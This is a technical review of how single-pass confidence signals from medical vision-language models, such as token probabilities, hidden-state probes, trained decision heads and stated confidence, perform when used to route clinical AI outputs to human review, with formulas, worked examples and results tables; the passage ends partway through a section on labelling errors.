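# Reliability of single-pass confidence estimates for routing clinical AI outputs to human review

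## What it means to route AI outputs by confidence

A confidence gate is a rule for deciding which of an AI system's outputs need human review. Each output has a score that estimates how likely it is to be correct. The gate accepts outputs that score at or above a threshold and refers the rest to a clinician. This appeals to hospitals because it could save clinicians work. A model that reads chest X-rays may be right about most of them, but if nobody can tell which ones, a radiologist has to check them all.

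The idea of routing outputs by confidence is much older than today's AI models. In 1957, C. K. Chow, who worked on character-reading machines at Burroughs, published a design with a "rejection channel" and proved which rule makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow's 1970 follow-up paper gives the rule in its simplest form, which is to reject a pattern, for rescanning or manual inspection, when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold.

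That proof assumes the machine has the true probabilities, but a neural network has only its own estimates of them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), warns that a gate based on a predictor's confidence depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure. It also separates ambiguity, where the input does not determine the answer or the model has learned the relation between them badly, from novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. A borderline image may well get a low confidence score, but an image from a scanner that was not in the training data is not guaranteed to get one.

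### What the gate acts on

The systems discussed here are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Their simplest output is a yes/no finding. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma, Google's family of open medical VLMs, a chest X-ray and a statement that the image shows a particular finding, and had it reply with one word.

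A free-text answer to a question about an image is harder to mark. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) gives an example in which the reference answer is "heart" and the model replies that the cardiac silhouette is enlarged, which the paper counts as correct. A written report is the hardest to mark because it makes many claims and can be right about the heart but wrong about the lungs. A single confidence score for the report would have to cover all of those claims. *CheXPoT* (2026) compared reports by the smaller MedGemma model with reference labels on 4,145 chest images. Of the reports that asserted lung opacity, 15.7% matched the reference label for that finding.

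A hospital can use a confidence gate in two ways. It can accept high-scoring outputs unread, so that the finding goes into the record without a clinician looking at the case. No one is then positioned to catch a high-scoring error before it reaches the patient. Or it can keep a clinician on every case, as before, and bring in a second reader when the score is low. The clinician can still catch a confident error, so the direct harm from bad scores is missed second readings that might have helped, plus colleagues' time spent on cases that did not need it. Bad scores can also do harm indirectly if the clinician reads less carefully after seeing a high score.

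Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) explain in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* that overconfidence risks missed or delayed diagnoses, while underconfidence sends clinicians cases they did not need to see. When outputs are accepted without human review, overconfident errors matter more because no later step can catch them. Evidence that a confidence score is good enough for deciding when to call in a second reader is therefore not enough to justify accepting any output unread.

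### One run of the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software converts the image and the question into a sequence of vectors and feeds them through the network's layers. Each layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for each token position. The network uses the last layer's hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. This is one forward pass. An answer longer than one token needs a forward pass for each token, with each new token added to the input. For these answers, "single-pass" confidence refers to the whole process of generating the answer once.

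For a yes/no finding the score falls out of the first token. Wienholt and colleagues take the probabilities of the two permitted answers and discard the rest of the vocabulary:

$$p_{\text{norm}}(\text{yes}) = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.54, with the remainder spread over irrelevant tokens. The formula gives 0.1 for "yes", so the answer is "no", with a confidence of 0.9. Developers can also estimate confidence from the model's hidden states. They collect outputs already marked right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the hidden state. Both methods take the score from the run that produced the answer, so neither needs repeated sampling or a second query.

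The alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how much its answers differ. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee et al., 2026) reports that semantic entropy, the standard method, typically generates 10 answers and then runs a separate language model on about 100 pairs of them to decide which ones mean the same thing. The paper also describes a variant for medical images that generates 20 answers. Average token probability requires only one answer and no other model, and a rerun gives the same score, which random sampling does not guarantee.

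Khanmohammadi and colleagues timed these methods on a single high-end graphics processor. Writing an answer took between a quarter of a second and 2.3 seconds, depending on the model. Scores from token probabilities added less than a millisecond and the simplest probe about a tenth of a millisecond, assuming the software had kept the hidden states from the original run. Some of the more elaborate probes feed the finished answer through the network again, which added between 0.18 and 2 seconds. Asking the question in eleven wordings took roughly ten times as long as answering it once, up to 25 seconds on the slowest model. For one-word answers, Wienholt and colleagues measured 53 to 79 milliseconds per decision in total, and about 0.2 seconds for all 14 findings on a chest X-ray.

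All of this requires access to the model's internals. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded, has the token probabilities and hidden states. Closed commercial interfaces do not return hidden states, and they return token probabilities only in some cases. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." (Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities.) Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, did get them with reasoning switched off, but received an empty list after also requesting output in a fixed machine-readable format, which hospital software would likely require. *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, contains a similar complaint about an older Gemini model. These are individual users' reports, and a vendor can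 add or remove access at any time, which is itself a reason not to build a gate on a commercial interface. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out that hospitals unable to send patient images to outside services can run open-weight models on their own hardware, which would also give them access to the internals.

Every chat interface offers stated confidence, where the model writes a number such as "95" next to its answer. The model generates this number as text, and it can differ considerably from the model's internal probabilities. Stated confidence is discussed below mainly because researchers have tested it more directly than those probabilities as a way to decide which outputs go to human review.

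### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a gate at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of outputs it accepts without human review, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted outputs. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, define both by counting. Of $n$ outputs, let $A$ be the number whose score reaches the threshold, and $W$ the number of wrong ones among those $A$. Then:

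$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{W}{A}$$

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The gate refers the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, including 60 of the errors. It accepts the other 800 (80% coverage), of which 40 are wrong (5% selective risk). This gate should be compared with one that refers 200 outputs at random. On average, the random gate would refer 20 errors and accept 80, so its selective risk would be 10%, the same as the model's error rate without a gate.

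| How the gate picks the 200 to refer | Errors referred | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| By the score in the example | 60 | 40 | 5% |
| By a perfect score | 100 | 0 | 0% |

So the score has halved the error rate among accepted outputs. It has also sent a clinician 200 outputs, of which 140 are correct and 60 are wrong, and the errors are caught only if the clinician notices and corrects them. If the hospital accepts the other 800 unread, 40 wrong outputs go through unchecked. If the gate only decides which outputs get a second reader, those 40 still get the usual first reading.

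The example is favourable to the technology. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested the stated confidence of eight open-weight vision-language models on brain scans of patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. They asked each model whether the image showed a tumour or gross abnormality, then checked every possible confidence threshold against the correct answers. No threshold selected even a small set of images with an error rate of 5% or less for any model.

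### Ranking and calibration

Coverage and selective risk belong to one threshold. Papers more often report two summaries of the score as a whole.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the example above, if the score took only two values, "accept" and "refer", its AUROC would be about 0.72.

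Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and the observed accuracy: of the outputs scored 0.8, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts outputs into bins by score, ten equal-width bins in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

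$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for routing. If all 1,000 outputs in the example had a score of 0.9, confidence would equal accuracy, because 900 of them are correct, and the ECE would be zero. But the tied scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a threshold could only accept or refer all the outputs together.

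*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that the larger MedGemma model stated nearly the same confidence every time it classified a patch of colorectal tissue. Explicitly telling it to lower its confidence on ambiguous patches changed the mean by 0.0007. On the validation data, routing by stated confidence was no better than routing at random. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy figures would not have seen this problem. The model's token probabilities may have held more information than its stated confidence.

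Poorly calibrated scores can also rank outputs perfectly. If 900 correct outputs all score 0.35 and 100 wrong ones all score 0.25, the ECE is 0.61, but a threshold of 0.3 accepts every correct output and refers every error. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues point out that the best coverage a gate can reach at a given error rate depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibrating the scores without changing their order doesn't affect it. Calibration matters when someone takes the number at face value, either by setting the threshold at 0.9 because that seems safe or by showing the score to a clinician.

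MedGemma's results show what could go wrong if a routing system took a model's confidence at face value. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), the smaller MedGemma model assessed 864 chest X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung. Its yes/no probabilities ranked the images usefully, with an AUROC of 0.795, but its mean confidence was 99.2% and its accuracy only 66.3%. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the system would accept more than nine in ten of its answers, and over a quarter of those would be wrong even if every answer sent for review was an error. Wienholt and colleagues found that the larger MedGemma model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.921, yet labeled every image abnormal because the useful threshold was 0.005, not the default 0.5.

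Those two AUROC figures measure how well the probability of "yes" ranks images that have the finding above images that lack it. A gate depends on a different ordering, with correct answers ranked above wrong ones. Papers call both measures AUROC, but a good value for one does not guarantee a good value for the other.

Even the right AUROC is not enough to judge a gate, because it averages over all scores, while a gate accepts only answers with high scores. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared two scores with almost identical AUROCs (0.627 and 0.625) on a large medical benchmark. With thresholds certified on labelled cases to keep selective risk below 20%, the gate accepted 2.1% of answers using one score and 7.1% using the other. Averages over conditions can also mislead. Lechuga López and colleagues found that models predicting 25 conditions in intensive-care patients had low overall ECE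 but were severely miscalibrated on individual conditions, especially the rarer ones. The models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident in wrong ones, so referring the uncertain cases could make performance worse on the cases that remained.

A respectable AUROC and a low ECE are therefore weak grounds for leaving a case unread, because the hospital's decision concerns particular errors among its own patients at the threshold it will use. The hospital needs evidence about those errors before it lets confidence scores determine who looks at a case.

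## Which confidence signals one generation pass provides

The choice of score depends first on how much access a hospital has to the model. Token probabilities require the least access, and hidden states require more. A trained decision head requires the most, since it involves changing the model itself.

### Output probabilities

The simplest score is the mean log-probability of the tokens in the answer. For an answer $r$ of $L$ tokens to an input $x$ (the image and the question):

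$$\ell = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(r_j \mid r_{<j}, x)$$

Values closer to zero mean higher confidence. Mean token entropy is a close relative. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary $V$ at each step, so lower values mean higher confidence:

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid r_{<j}, x)\,\log p(v \mid r_{<j}, x)$$

Unlike the chosen token's probability, entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy at that step is 0.69 when one other token has the remaining probability and 2.65 when fifty others split it equally. Computing entropy requires the full list of probabilities, but some interfaces return only the top 20 alternatives.

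Averaging token log-probabilities can hide uncertainty about a clinically important word. For example, suppose each word in the answer "There is a small left pleural effusion" is one token, "left" has a probability of 0.5, and the other six words each have a probability of 0.99. The average is equivalent to about 0.90 per token, so the answer looks fairly safe even though the side of the chest is very uncertain. An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.90 gets almost the same score.

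Asadi and colleagues tested average token probability on 16 combinations of medical VLM and question set. It did about as well as chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.513. AUROCs ranged from 0.305 to 0.751, so in some combinations the wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than the right ones. The standard deviation of the token log-probabilities, with high values treated as a sign of error, did much better, with a mean AUROC of 0.670. In the example above, this standard deviation is 0.24 for the answer with the doubtful "left" and zero for the answer whose tokens all have the same probability.

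This spread comes from the same numbers as the average and needs no extra generation pass, but a one-token answer has no spread to measure. There is also some doubt about the labels, because an automatic grader, GREEN, decided which answers were wrong. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GREEN becomes much less reliable outside radiology, and the highest AUROC that Asadi and colleagues list for the spread, 0.806, is on pathology questions.

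For a yes/no finding, the normalised score from the previous section depends only on the gap between two of the model's raw outputs, or logits, written $z$ here:

$$p_{\text{norm}}(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

Wienholt and colleagues compared this score with the raw $p(\text{yes})$ and with a probability the model wrote out as text. They used six sets of medical images and asked about each finding separately. The table gives the average AUROC for the larger MedGemma model.

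| Image set | Normalised score | Raw p(yes) | Written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.743 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.625 |
| NCT-CRC-HE (colorectal tissue) | 0.783 | 0.796 | 0.642 |
| DERM12345 (skin) | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.547 |
| HAM10000 (skin) | 0.654 | 0.607 | 0.542 |
| G1020 (retina, glaucoma) | 0.494 | 0.489 | 0.487 |

The normalised score beat the written number on every set except the retinal one, where all three scores were at chance. The methods ranked differently on the other three models in the study, so the advantage may not carry over to a different VLM. On CheXpert, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of score, as the general-purpose Gemma-3 of the same size got only 0.535 with the normalised score.

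In the study, lowering the "no finding" threshold to 0.005 stopped the larger MedGemma model from calling every chest X-ray abnormal. It then recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays, but it also called 30.4% of the abnormal ones normal. The threshold was chosen on separate validation images to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is the wrong target for a hospital that wants to leave normal X-rays unread.

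Among the other findings, the best threshold was 0.072 for fluid around the lung but 0.899 for support devices such as tubes. It was below 0.5 for 11 of 13 findings, perhaps partly because the prompt instructed the model to answer "no" whenever the image was indeterminate.

### Turning a disease score into a confidence

The AUROCs in the table are for detecting findings, so the score still has to be converted into a confidence that the answer is right. With the threshold at 0.5, confidence can be the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the normalised score. This no longer works if the threshold changes. For example, if the threshold for "no finding" is 0.005, an X-ray scoring 0.004 is classified as "abnormal" with an apparent confidence of 0.996, even though its score is just below the threshold.

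Distance from the threshold $t$ is a better guide. It works best on the log-odds scale:

$$c = \bigl|\operatorname{logit}(p) - \operatorname{logit}(t)\bigr|, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The X-ray scoring 0.004 now gets a confidence of 0.22, while one scoring 0.02 gets 1.40 and one scoring 0.0001 gets 3.92. Plain subtraction would give all the "abnormal" answers confidences within a range only 0.005 wide.

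An output's distance from the decision threshold ranks it by confidence, but converting that distance into a probability of being correct requires labelled cases. The distance also gives the same confidence to a "yes" and a "no" equally far from the threshold, which may be a mistake. When a disease is rare, a "no" close to the threshold is usually right, but a "yes" equally close may well be wrong.

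Sabbaghziarani and colleagues give an identity that separates these effects for any confidence score on a yes/no question. Let $c$ be the confidence and $k$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{Cov}(c,k) ={}& q(1-q)(\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}})(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV}) \\ &+ q\operatorname{Cov}(c,k \mid \text{yes}) + (1-q)\operatorname{Cov}(c,k \mid \text{no})\end{aligned}$$

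Here $q$ is the share of "yes" answers, $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the mean confidences of the two answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are correct. The first line is positive when the answer with the higher mean confidence is also more often correct in that group of patients. Only the second line reflects whether confidence separates correct from incorrect answers among cases that got the same answer.

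A brain-scan study shows how little a model's stated confidence can add to its answer. One model, Gemma-4-12B, stated an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it reported one that wasn't there. On scans of healthy volunteers, where every "yes" is wrong, the correlation between its confidence and correctness was −0.821. Among patients the correlation was positive, and it changed sign between the two groups for all eight models. For two of the models, accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence covered more scans at a 20% error limit than any confidence threshold did.

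Those were stated confidences, but token probabilities can go wrong in a similar way. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* had the larger MedGemma model choose among nine types of colorectal tissue. The token-based confidence was the probability of the first token of the chosen label $a$, renormalised over the nine labels:

$$c = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{m=1}^{9} p(m)}$$

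On patches from a second group of patients, routing by this score was worse than routing at random. The model labelled 57.5% of the patches smooth muscle, with a mean confidence of 0.942, but only 13.0% of those labels were correct. Its "background" and "adipose" labels had lower confidence (0.805 and 0.840) and were correct 88% of the time. Within a single label the score could work well, with an AUROC of 0.904 among patches labelled background, but ranking all the patches together placed most of the errors among the highest-confidence predictions. These patches came from only 25 slides, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

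Wienholt and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.783 with the same size of MedGemma on the tissue collection that supplied this study's validation patches. Their result doesn't contradict this study's, because they asked about one tissue type at a time and measured how well the score detected it. That doesn't show that confidence in a nine-way choice will track correctness.

The study's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which often left out some of the nine labels. A missing label adds nothing to the denominator, so the renormalised score goes up. On the validation patches, the score beat random routing overall but did worse than random on the patches where all nine labels were present.

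### Probes on hidden states

To train a probe, the developer runs the model once on each labelled case, saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token position, and records whether the answer was right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$). A logistic probe has one weight for each number in $h$, plus a constant:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy between the scores and the labels, plus a penalty on large weights:

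$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\log\hat{c}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{c}_i)\bigr] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The penalty matters because $h$ holds around 4,000 numbers in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a developer may have only a few hundred labelled answers. A small neural probe has one or more layers between $h$ and the score, so it can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses. Neither method changes the VLM.

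The developer also has to decide whether to read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. At the end of the prompt, the model has processed the image and the question but has not written anything, so the hospital could skip generation for cases it is going to refer anyway. Reading at the end of the answer means waiting for the model to finish, but the hidden state then reflects what it wrote. This matters most when the software samples answers at random, because the same prompt can then lead to a right or wrong answer, and a probe that reads only the prompt gives both the same score.

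The main designs from before 2025 differ mostly in their inputs. P(IK) (2022), where IK stands for "I know", uses the model's state before generation. SAPLMA (2023) uses a hidden layer's activations on the finished answer, usually at the last token. InternalInspector (2024) passes attention, feed-forward and residual states from every layer through an image-recognition network with 11.3 million parameters. Semantic entropy probes (2024) also use hidden states, but they predict how much the model's answers would vary across repeated samples, so training them requires sampled answers but no right/wrong labels. The next section covers ReXTrust, a related detector for radiology reports, because it deals with marking individual claims.

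*HALP* (Kogilathota, G and colleagues, 2026) tested which internal features of a VLM carry useful information. The study ran eight VLMs on 10,000 general image questions and trained small neural probes on three kinds of features, all available before the model generates the first word of its answer. Probes on the image encoder's output, which doesn't depend on the question, had an average AUROC of 0.694. Probes on the language model's hidden state averaged 0.685 at the last image token and 0.873 at the last question token. At the last question token, seven of the eight models scored between 0.896 and 0.935, while FastVLM scored 0.614.

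Those figures probably overstate the probes' performance. The validation questions were a random fifth of the six benchmarks that also supplied the training questions. If some benchmarks are harder than others, a probe can do well partly by detecting the type of question. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL, the image encoder's output reached 0.787 even though it contained no information about the question. That is hard to explain unless errors are more common with some types of image.

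Probe designs have become more elaborate over time, but it isn't clear that they needed to. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared logistic regression with twelve more complicated designs on three text-only language models and three datasets. Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and none of the alternatives beat it. Most of the signal lay along a single direction, from the average hidden state of factual answers to that of false ones. A score based on that direction alone reached an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction reduced the probe's performance to chance.

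The choice of layer made a modest difference, and the best layer varied by model. Using the middle layer without any search gave 0.941. Averaging the probes from the five best layers gave 0.954 and added about 35 seconds of training.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with compressed models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, neural and linear probes differed by at most 0.01.

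Both studies gave the models ready-made true and false answers and read the hidden states as the models processed them. A gate has to sort answers that the model generated itself. The model's wrong answers are then the ones it assigned the highest probability, and they may look much more like its right ones. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to ready-made answers and cite another study in which neural probes did beat linear ones on freely generated text. They also find that the direction separating true from false differs between datasets, so a probe trained on one kind of question may work poorly on another.

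*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several signals from one pass: token uncertainty, image features, and features that link the image to the text. It trains a network to weigh them and reports better detection than earlier methods on general image questions. For a hospital with a few hundred labelled cases, a linear probe still seems the sensible place to start, because it is the least likely to overfit.

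### Training a probe with a blacked-out image

A VLM can answer correctly without using the image, because the question alone may suggest the likely answer. An ordinary probe trains only on hidden states produced with the image, so it has no examples of states produced without it for comparison. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group behind *Adapt or Calibrate?*, adds this comparison in a method called BICR (blind-image contrastive ranking).

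During training, the developer runs the VLM twice on each question, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. Both times the software saves the last layer's hidden state at the last prompt token. One small neural probe scores both states, giving $p^{\text{real}}$ and $p^{\text{black}}$. The training loss has three terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy on the real-image scores, with a weight that balances right and wrong answers. The second, a Brier score, penalises the squared gap between the score and the outcome:

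$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{brier}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(p_i^{\text{real}} - y_i\bigr)^2$$

The third compares the two views, and only for questions the model answered correctly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - (p_i^{\text{real}} - p_i^{\text{black}})\bigr)}{\sum_i y_i}$$

If the margin $\gamma$ is 0.2 and a correct answer scores 0.8 with the image and 0.7 without it, the penalty is 0.1. It disappears once the black-image score falls to 0.6. Wrong answers are left out because an answer can be wrong whether or not the model used the image. The total loss is a weighted sum:

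$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bce}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{brier}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

An automatic search sets $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. In use, the VLM processes only the real image, and the probe takes one hidden state as input. BICR therefore needs no more computation per case than any other probe of its size.

The test covered five open-weight VLMs and 30,514 questions. These are the averages over the five models:

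| Method | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | Hidden state before the answer | 0.786 | 0.071 |
| P(IK) | Hidden state before the answer | 0.766 | 0.093 |
| InternalInspector | Internal states from all layers | 0.749 | 0.083 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden state after the answer | 0.729 | 0.122 |
| Self-probing | A second query asking for a number | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| P(True) | A second query asking yes or no | 0.557 | 0.380 |

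Unlike the studies that used ready-made answers, this one scored answers the models wrote themselves. Simpler methods still did fairly well, and P(IK) ranked answers better than InternalInspector despite being far smaller. Reading the model's internal state after the answer did not help here, although SAPLMA kept its published design while the P(IK) probe was tuned the same way as BICR.

BICR's AUROC is about 0.02 higher than that of P(IK), the well-tuned plain probe. The paper reports a larger difference, 0.033, from removing BICR's ranking term. But that reduced version, trained on cross-entropy alone, scored 0.753, which is lower than P(IK) even though both use the same kind of probe and the same loss. The comparison with P(IK) is therefore the safer measure of what the black images add.

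All the training questions and 41.2% of the test questions came from GQA, a set of questions about everyday pictures, and only 14.9% of the test questions were medical. The averages of 78.6% AUROC and 7.1% ECE are therefore weak evidence of how the scores would perform in a radiology department. On the harder sets, which include the medical one, BICR's advantage was mainly in calibration, and it did not consistently rank answers better than the other probes did. Even in the pooled results, 8.7% of answers with a score of 0.8 or more were wrong. The discussion of thresholds covers results on medical questions alone, and a separate section covers whether probes ignore the image.

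### Trained decision heads

A decision head is an extra output layer that returns a probability for each allowed answer, so the model doesn't have to write the answer as text. The idea became popular in 2026 with Jev, a proprietary text-only model. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) applies it to medical images.

The prompt lists the allowed answers and puts a marker token after each one. The head reads the hidden state at each marker, $h_k$, together with a state that represents the whole case. It turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

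$$z_k = f(h_{\text{case}}, h_k), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the correct labels, averaged over all decisions and images. The head trains first, with the medical VLM frozen. In a second stage, the head trains together with small add-on weights inside the VLM, which changes about 1.6% of the parameters. One pass can then return all 14 findings on a chest X-ray.

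Tang and Chen trained a second copy of the same vision-language model (VLM) on the same images to write its answers as text, and reconstructed its probabilities from the tokens. Compared with this text version, the decision head reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.08 on classification, from 0.30 to 0.01 on chest findings, from 0.42 to 0.04 on cell counts, and from 0.13 to 0.09 on measurements such as how well the heart pumps. Accuracy was about the same, except that the text version was better at counting.

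Better calibration did not make the scores better at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how far a score separates groups with different accuracy, fell slightly on classification (from 0.094 to 0.086) and sharply on chest findings (from 0.078 to 0.010). Average selective risk on chest findings fell from 0.247 to 0.013, but it also falls when a model makes fewer errors, so the drop doesn't show whether the ranking improved.

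The tests were small, with 200 images for most tasks, and drew on the same sources as the training data. Tang and Chen also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the output format from that of the extra head and the larger number of labels per image. Training the add-on weights changes the answers as well as the scores, so a hospital would need to check the model's accuracy again. A trained head also still needs a local threshold. Wienholt and colleagues cite a benchmark on 37 datasets in which Jev's yes/no probabilities ranked cases well, but 0.5 was the wrong cutoff.

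### Sampling, second queries and stated confidence

Several well-known methods need more than one pass or don't use the model's internals. They are useful mainly for checking whether scores taken from the internals in a single pass are less reliable.

Semantic entropy depends on the total probability of each group $C$ of sampled answers that mean the same thing:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{C} p(C)\log p(C)$$

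If the model repeats one wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. Liao and colleagues argue that medical VLMs are prone to this because they rely on the wording of the question. Their earlier method, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), compares the spread of answers on the original image with the spread on a distorted copy. *UniVRSE* extends VASE to written reports by splitting them into single claims and checking each one.

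In the tests by Asadi and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.574 and VASE 0.596. Both fell short of the 0.670 from the spread of log-probabilities in a single answer. Their own method, CEBaG, multiplies that spread, $s$, by a term for how much the image changed the probability of the answer:

$$\text{CEBaG} = s\left(1 + \frac{|G|}{L}\right), \qquad G = \log p(r \mid \text{image, question}) - \log p(r \mid \text{question})$$

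Comparing scores with and without the image takes one generation and two scoring passes. This method averaged 0.679, only 0.009 more than the spread alone, so using one pass lost very little, at least on these question sets.

P(True) shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "yes":

$$c = p(\text{yes} \mid \text{image, question, answer, "Is this correct?"})$$

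Self-probing prompts the model for a number instead. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) words the prompt for a medical VLM as a request to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the proposed answer is to be correct for the image. Both methods did much worse than the probes in the BICR comparison, and they require a second query.

The colorectal tissue study used the same prompt to compare stated confidence from the larger MedGemma model and Gemma-3, the general model from which MedGemma derives. MedGemma's confidence was nearly constant, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.499 on the validation patches and 0.528 on the second group of patients. Gemma-3 used nine different values and reached 0.698 and 0.709. When the 15% of validation patches with the lowest confidence were referred, accuracy on the rest rose from 35.5% to 40.4% for Gemma-3 and from 40.6% to 40.7% for MedGemma. Gemma-3's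 confidence was therefore more useful, although its answers were less accurate and neither model was accurate enough to use.

The failure also depended on the prompt. With a restructured prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, MedGemma's stated confidence was about as useful for routing as Gemma-3's, but MedGemma's accuracy fell to about 27%. The prompt that produced the useless confidence had won an earlier comparison based only on classification performance. Anyone who chooses a prompt that way and adds a confidence gate afterwards could have the same problem.

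The table lists what each signal requires. The labels column covers only the labels needed to compute the score. For every signal, a hospital still needs labelled local cases to choose a threshold.

| Signal | Access | Training labels | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or spread of token log-probabilities | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None | Under a millisecond |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary | None | Under a millisecond |
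| Normalised yes/no score | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | None | Under a millisecond |
| Probe before the answer (P(IK), HALP, BICR) | Hidden states | Right/wrong marks on the model's answers | About 0.1 milliseconds for the simplest |
| Probe after the answer (SAPLMA) | Hidden states | Right/wrong marks on the model's answers | Similar if the software kept the states, otherwise another pass |
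| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None, but several sampled answers per training question | Similar to other simple probes |
| Decision head (OmniMed-Jev) | Weights, with permission to train them | Correct answers for each type of decision | One pass in place of generation |
| Stated confidence | Text only | None | A few more tokens |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None | A second query |
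| CEBaG | Token probabilities with and without the image | None | Two scoring passes |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated sampling, with token probabilities | None | About 10 generations and 100 comparisons by another model |

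## Deciding what counts as an error and scoring written reports

A probe learns to predict whatever is labeled as an error. If correct answers are labeled wrong because their wording differs from the reference, the probe learns to associate unusual wording with error. The hospital then uses the same kind of labels to set the threshold and measure selective risk, so a flaw in them can go unnoticed at every later step.

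### Who marks the answers

Right/wrong marks can come from several places, which differ a great deal in cost.

| Source of the mark | What it checks the AI output against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| String match | A reference answer, word for word after tidying | Rejects correct paraphrases |
| Language-model judge | A reference answer, by meaning | Accepts some vague or invalid answers |
| Original report | What the radiologist wrote at the time | Omits findings and contains errors |
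| Expert consensus | The image, which specialists read again | Slow and expensive |
| Patient outcome | Later surgery, tests or recovery | Exists only for patients with follow-up |

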